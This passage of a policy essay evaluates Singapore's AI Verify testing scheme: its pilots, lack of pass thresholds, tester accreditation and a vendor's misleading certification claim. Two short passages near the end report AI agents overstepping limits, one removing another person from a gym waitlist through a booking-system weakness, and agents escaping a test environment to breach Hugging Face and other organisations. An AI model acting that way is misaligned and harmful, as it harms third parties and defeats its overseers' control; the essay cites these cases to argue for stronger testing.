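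Seven premier members would set the foundation's strategy and plan AI Verify's development: IMDA, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and Aicadium, an AI company set up by the state investor Temasek. According to the release, the foundation also had more than 50 general members, including DBS, Meta and Singapore Airlines, while Mah reported more than 60. These figures are separate from the count of 50 companies that had shown interest in the pilot.

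The arrangement brought in expertise and money that a small agency would struggle to find alone. It also let companies that sell AI help decide how companies should test AI. IBM now supplied components of the toolkit, had used it in the pilot and helped direct it. In IMDA's *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say*, IBM promised to support the framework in its own AI governance platform, which gave it a commercial interest in AI Verify. This doesn't make IBM's feedback wrong, and its call for better technical tests was critical of the toolkit. Microsoft's statement in the same collection repeats its endorsement from the 2022 launch word for word, so it isn't evidence of anything learned during the pilot.

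### Results and thresholds

The pilot made some progress on its first two aims. Companies applied AI Verify to lending, income prediction and vehicle charging, and IBM identified where the tests needed improvement. The case studies contain a few practices that others could copy, such as X0PA's pipeline for repeated bias checks. The best-documented progress on compatibility is IMDA's own work with foreign agencies and standards bodies, and the companies' accounts add little to it.

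There is no sign of an agreed threshold. In January 2023, halfway through the pilot, Yeong, Lee and Tan, three officials who worked on AI Verify, still described benchmarks as something to develop after more companies had used it. Their *How Singapore is developing trustworthy AI* proposed roundtables and industry workshops, much as the government had at the launch. The June 2023 release had no thresholds either.

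IMDA and the foundation do not appear to have published aggregate results from the pilot or any participant's test report. Companies had good reasons to keep their reports private. A bank, for example, gains little by announcing that its credit model works less well for one group of customers. But without published results, companies could not use one another's results to set thresholds. A lender that found one group's approval rate was 0.8 times another's could not learn from the pilot whether other lenders' models did better or worse.

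The remaining evidence is mostly a set of success stories on the website of the foundation that promotes AI Verify, which introduces them as accounts of how companies "have benefitted". Its form for new contributors includes questions about challenges and about whether the company would recommend AI Verify. Singapore Airlines was candid about the unsupported model, but a company that gave up on the toolkit or discovered an embarrassing bias had little reason to fill in the form. The case studies are therefore decent evidence that companies could install the toolkit and found the checklist useful, but weak evidence that testing made their AI systems fairer or safer.

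The foundation and IMDA published much more from a separate pilot in 2025, which paired testing firms with organisations that used generative AI. The AI Verify Foundation released a main report and 17 case studies. *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) reports that participants were still asking for industry standards on "what to test" and "how to test", three years after IMDA first set out to seek a consensus. The foundation expects participants in a later testing sandbox to publish limited details, but "not actual test results".

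## Reactions to governance by voluntary testing

### The reception in 2022

The first praise for AI Verify came with the government's own press release in May 2022. IMDA's *Annex A* to that release collects the companies' statements. DBS and Microsoft praised the tool, and Erin Egan, Meta's chief privacy officer, called it "a valuable instrument to guide the industry". Standard Chartered hoped the framework would connect with those of other jurisdictions. The statements show that large companies liked a voluntary tool. None of the companies criticized it, as one would expect in a press release, and none asked for binding rules.

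iTnews Asia's *Singapore's AI verification framework welcomed by industry* relied largely on the same statements. It also quoted Chia Song Hwee of Temasek, who expected the toolkit to turn concepts of responsible AI into practical applications. Temasek is the state's investment company, so this was hardly an outside opinion.

In June 2022, Sarah Cameron, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, pointed out that nobody could assess the whole toolkit without joining the pilot. Mark Tan, a partner in the firm's Singapore joint venture, was more enthusiastic and hoped that self-assessment would lead companies to improve their systems.

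The business site Vulcan Post was more sceptical that year. It asked how anyone would know that the data a company fed into the toolkit were accurate, and suggested using AI Verify to supplement the existing guidance.

### Companies that set their own test

A company that picks its own claims, metrics and evidence can set itself a test it is sure to pass. The employer in the shortlisting example could report equal true positive rates and leave out the gap in selection rates.

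IMDA replied that companies first needed common tests and a common report format, and that benchmarks and outside auditors could follow. This is reasonable, since an auditor needs something to audit against. But this sequence also meant that companies mostly checked their own work for almost three years.

Outside testers got a larger role in February 2025, when IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. They matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including Germany, Taiwan and the United States. According to the AI Verify Foundation's main report, each application had to use at least one large language model and be live or intended for release. The organisation that tested an application could not be the one that built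 or deployed it. The pilot covered only technical tests, which had to examine the whole application, including the documents and software around the model.

Changi General Hospital's application shows why that matters. It summarises patients' medical reports and recommends follow-up care. The hospital began by comparing the final output with a human expert's answer. The testing firm Softserve added two intermediate tests:

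1. Did the application extract the right facts from the reports?
2. What would the standard medical guideline, written as a fixed decision tree, recommend on the basis of those facts?

If the final recommendation is wrong, these tests help show whether the application misread a report or misapplied the guideline. An overall quality score could hide the error. For example, a colonoscopy summary might be nearly all correct but still useless because it omits the number of polyps.

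Participants found it harder to decide what to test than to run the tests. Accuracy was a concern in 15 of the 17 cases and unfair bias in five. Thirteen participants struggled to find or create suitable test data. Both human reviewers and language models evaluated results in at least 13 cases, and the foundation advised calibrating the models' judgements against those of people. Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks.

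Most testers used only a few hundred test cases, which limits what they could conclude. A chatbot with a true error rate of 1% would still make no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen cases about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. This level of assurance may be good enough for an office helpdesk but not for a hospital.

Detecting rare failures takes far more tests. In a guest essay in the report, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI suggests about 10,000 prompts to catch a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence. That is too few, because the chance of seeing at least one such failure in *n* prompts is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which is only 63% for 10,000 prompts. Reaching 99.99% takes about 92,000.

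The pilot partly addressed the objection because someone other than the developer ran the tests, but the deployers still decided which risks mattered, and IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation did not ask to see the results. The Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which followed in July 2025, has a similar design. The foundation introduces companies to testers, and each company then chooses one through commercial discussions. A tester who is too strict may therefore lose the next client, a problem financial auditors also face.

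In May 2026, the AI Verify Foundation announced an accreditation programme for testing firms. On 14 October, IMDA named the first five: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five had been testers in the 2025 pilot. Under the terms in the foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, the foundation checks a firm's specific testing services, track record, finances and capacity. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. It gives buyers a reason to trust a tester's competence, but a company can still hire an accredited tester to examine only the risks the company expects to handle well.

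### No agreed pass mark

The missing thresholds are a separate problem, because without them a customer can't judge whether a result is good enough, even if the test is honest and independent. IMDA does not appear to have set any thresholds since the first version.

This is partly because testers don't yet measure things in the same way. In AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, the closing chapter of the 2025 pilot report, participants ask for standards that would let two testers get the same result on the same system. A maximum error rate of 2% is of little use if one tester measures 1% and another measures 4% on the same system. In three of the pilot's cases, testers had trouble repeating even their own results because the application gave different answers to the same input.

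Singapore has therefore concentrated on testing methods. In April 2026 it proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8 (Enterprise Singapore, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, 2026). The proposal covers benchmarking and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). If the international standards committee for AI adopts it, results from different testers should be easier to compare, though someone would still have to decide which results are acceptable.

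Resaro, one of the accredited firms, rates quality on five levels instead of pass or fail, according to Tech Edition's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance*. The indicators depend on the use case. The ratings give buyers more information, but buyers still have to choose the level they need. In July 2026, Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* still listed "meaningful thresholds" among the requirements for rigorous evaluation.

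IMDA's *Singapore Unveils Insights from World's First Technical Testing of Real World Applications* (2025) reports that the risks of generative AI often depend on the industry, use, culture and language. This is a good argument against a single pass mark for all AI, and there may never be one. But it does less to justify having no pass mark in credit scoring or hiring, where many companies use similar models to make similar decisions.

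### "AI VERIFY certified"

X0PA AI advertises an AI Verify certification, although AI Verify does not give a pass or fail result. In a description of its products, the company calls itself "AI VERIFY certified" and "the only HRTech platform with this ethical AI certification". Its company timeline records that it acquired "AI Verify Status" in 2023. On its blog, the company describes AI Verify as a "seal of approval for ethical AI" and writes that systems confirm their ethical soundness by passing the tests.

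This contradicts IMDA's description of AI Verify, and no certificate of this kind exists. X0PA also advertises "bias-free" selection, despite IMDA's disclaimer about bias. In the 2022 annex, X0PA's founder, Nina Alag Suri, had more accurately called AI Verify a "tool and guide".

The claim is also too broad. X0PA's public case study concerns only its shortlisting model. The company now sells a suite of products, including AI agents that screen candidates, communicate with them and join interviews. An employer who reads "certified" may assume that someone tested these too.

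The blog post also cites an endorsement by the World Economic Forum. Its references include two articles on the Forum's website, and the one about AI Verify was written by three Singapore officials who worked on it.

An AI Verify report contains more information than a badge. A careful employer can ask X0PA for the report and check which model the company tested, when, and with which fairness metric. But people use badges to avoid making such checks, and job applicants cannot demand the report.

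Accreditation could also cause the same confusion, since a company could present a test by an accredited firm as official approval of its product. To prevent this, the foundation's terms state that accreditation does not certify AI systems as completely safe, and that an assessment covers only the agreed scope and not later changes to the system.

### Generative AI and agents

AI Verify's technical tests could not handle chatbots, and Singapore responded at first with separate projects. It opened a sandbox for evaluating generative AI in October 2023 and published a governance framework for generative AI in 2024. That year the AI Verify Foundation also released Project Moonshot, an open-source toolkit for testing applications built on large language models.

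IMDA extended AI Verify's testing framework to generative AI only in May 2025, according to AI Verify Foundation's *News*, two and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. IMDA also published a draft starter kit for testing applications, which covers the risks of hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. Companies can use Moonshot to run the tests.

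By then AI agents were becoming more common, and they need different tests because they take actions as well as produce text. Only three of the 17 applications in the 2025 pilot used a language model to direct an agentic workflow. In January 2026 Singapore published a governance framework for agents, and on 14 October IMDA followed it with a testing guide. AsiaOne describes four steps in the guide: identifying risks, designing tests, analysing the results and logs, and continuing to monitor and retest.

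Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*, reports that the guide covers which tools an agent used, what information it accessed and whether it kept within its permissions. A recent incident shows why testing only the final output isn't enough. An agent asked to book a gym class in Australia found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. A test that checked only whether the user got a place might have counted this as a success.

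In *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?* (Issues in Science and Technology, summer 2025), Manoj Harjani argued that AI governance concentrates too much on accidental harm such as bias and too little on deliberate misuse and manipulation. The newer tests partly address this criticism. Testers in seven of the 17 pilot cases used red teaming, and in October 2026 IMDA announced a taskforce on AI-enabled cyber threats to the telecommunications and media sector. The taskforce's guidelines are due in the first half of 2027.

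### Who uses it

Lim and Chng (2024), in *Verifying AI*, looked at the project's page on GitHub, the site where developers share and edit its code, and counted 14 active contributors. Activity was also infrequent. Sun Sun Lim is at Singapore Management University and Gerry Chng at Deloitte, and they were sympathetic to the project. They thought it gave risk managers something that earlier fairness libraries had offered only to data scientists. But they found that the documentation tried to address too many audiences at once, and that the three user stories then available had little detail about how companies had used the tool. (They misdate the Model Framework, which does not affect the count.)

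Fourteen contributors is a small community for a project that relied on outsiders to write new tests. The count does not measure how many companies use the software, since a company can use it privately without contributing.

There appears to be no later published count of contributors and no current figure for companies that use the toolkit. The foundation had 200 member organisations by mid-2025, up from 50 or 60 when it began, but members need not have tested anything. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports 30 applications tested through the sandbox, from 14 sectors and 12 geographies. That equals the pilot's 17 applications plus the 13 newest case studies, so the sandbox seems to have added 13 in its first ten months. The new cases include a hospital chatbot for junior doctors and a chatbot that gives children emotional support.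 The variety is impressive, but the numbers are small for a scheme meant to serve companies worldwide.

### Three conditions for success

In 2023 the Future of Privacy Forum wrote that AI Verify would need wider recognition and adoption, and that these depended on three things.

Companies need access at little or no cost. AI Verify has largely met this condition because its toolkit has been free to download since June 2023, though staff time and outside testers still cost money. After the 2025 pilot, Nicolas Miailhe of the testing firm PRISM Eval complained of "too much headache over the cost and complexity" of testing, especially for organisations without large security budgets or expertise in language models.

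**IMDA has to convince companies of AI Verify's value.** The Forum meant that AI Verify should be technically sound, work on newer and larger models, and protect trade secrets. Coverage of newer and larger models has grown, although it came late. The original toolkit protects secrets well because it runs on a company's own computers, but outside testing makes them harder to protect, and participants in five of the pilot's cases reported constraints from confidentiality, privacy or security. Companies have published little evidence that testing improved their systems.

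The Forum considered compatibility with foreign rules perhaps the most important condition for voluntary testing. IMDA and NIST published a crosswalk in 2023 and another in 2025, which covers NIST's generative AI profile. Teo said the new one would make it easier for businesses to meet their AI safety obligations in both countries. However, the NIST framework is also voluntary, so the mapping reduces duplicated work but doesn't satisfy any law.

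Outside auditors can certify a company's management of AI against ISO/IEC 42001. Although AI Verify is mapped to that standard, an AI Verify report does not replace their audit. The foundation's announcements include no similar mapping to the EU's AI Act, the first law on the Forum's list.

### Voluntary tests or binding rules

In its 2023 slides for ISO/IEC JTC 1, IMDA called it "premature to impose hard regulations" on such a young and fast-moving technology. AI Verify's history supports this view. If Singapore had made the 2022 tests compulsory, the law would soon have required companies to run tests that did not work on their chatbots. Under the voluntary scheme, IMDA could publish an incomplete tool and keep changing it. Companies may also be more willing to let outsiders examine a live product when bad results do not go to a regulator.

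Companies still face other constraints when testing is voluntary. In *Assurance as Infrastructure*, Lim How Khang describes how Singapore combines testing with existing laws for particular areas and targeted interventions. *Governing intelligence* attributes Singapore's preference for soft law partly to its position between the United States and China. A small country that depends on both has reason to avoid rules that clash with either.

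One argument for binding rules is that some companies won't volunteer. A company that suspects its hiring model is biased has little reason to test it and even less to publish the result, and a rejected applicant cannot make the employer run AI Verify. Harjani doubts that existing laws and voluntary guidance are enough for the riskier uses of AI.

Events in 2026 strengthened that case. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, Meta and Google then reported that their agents had also hacked other organisations. Hugging Face had not agreed to take that risk, and a voluntary scheme gives nobody the power to make a developer stop. A Singapore law might not have helped much either, because the developers are American.

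Much of the disagreement is about whether the government must know what counts as a good result before it can legislate. It could require companies to test their systems and disclose the results without setting a pass mark. For example, every large lender might have to publish the ratio of approval rates between groups, which AI Verify's fairness libraries can already calculate. This would produce the comparative data that the voluntary pilots did not. Foreign law already influences what companies measure. In the 2025 pilot, the recruitment company MIND Interview tested for unfair bias, a key concern of hiring laws in many countries, and reported ratios by sex and race. A duty to test and disclose would be harder to write for AI agents, because IMDA published its first guide to testing them only in October 2026.
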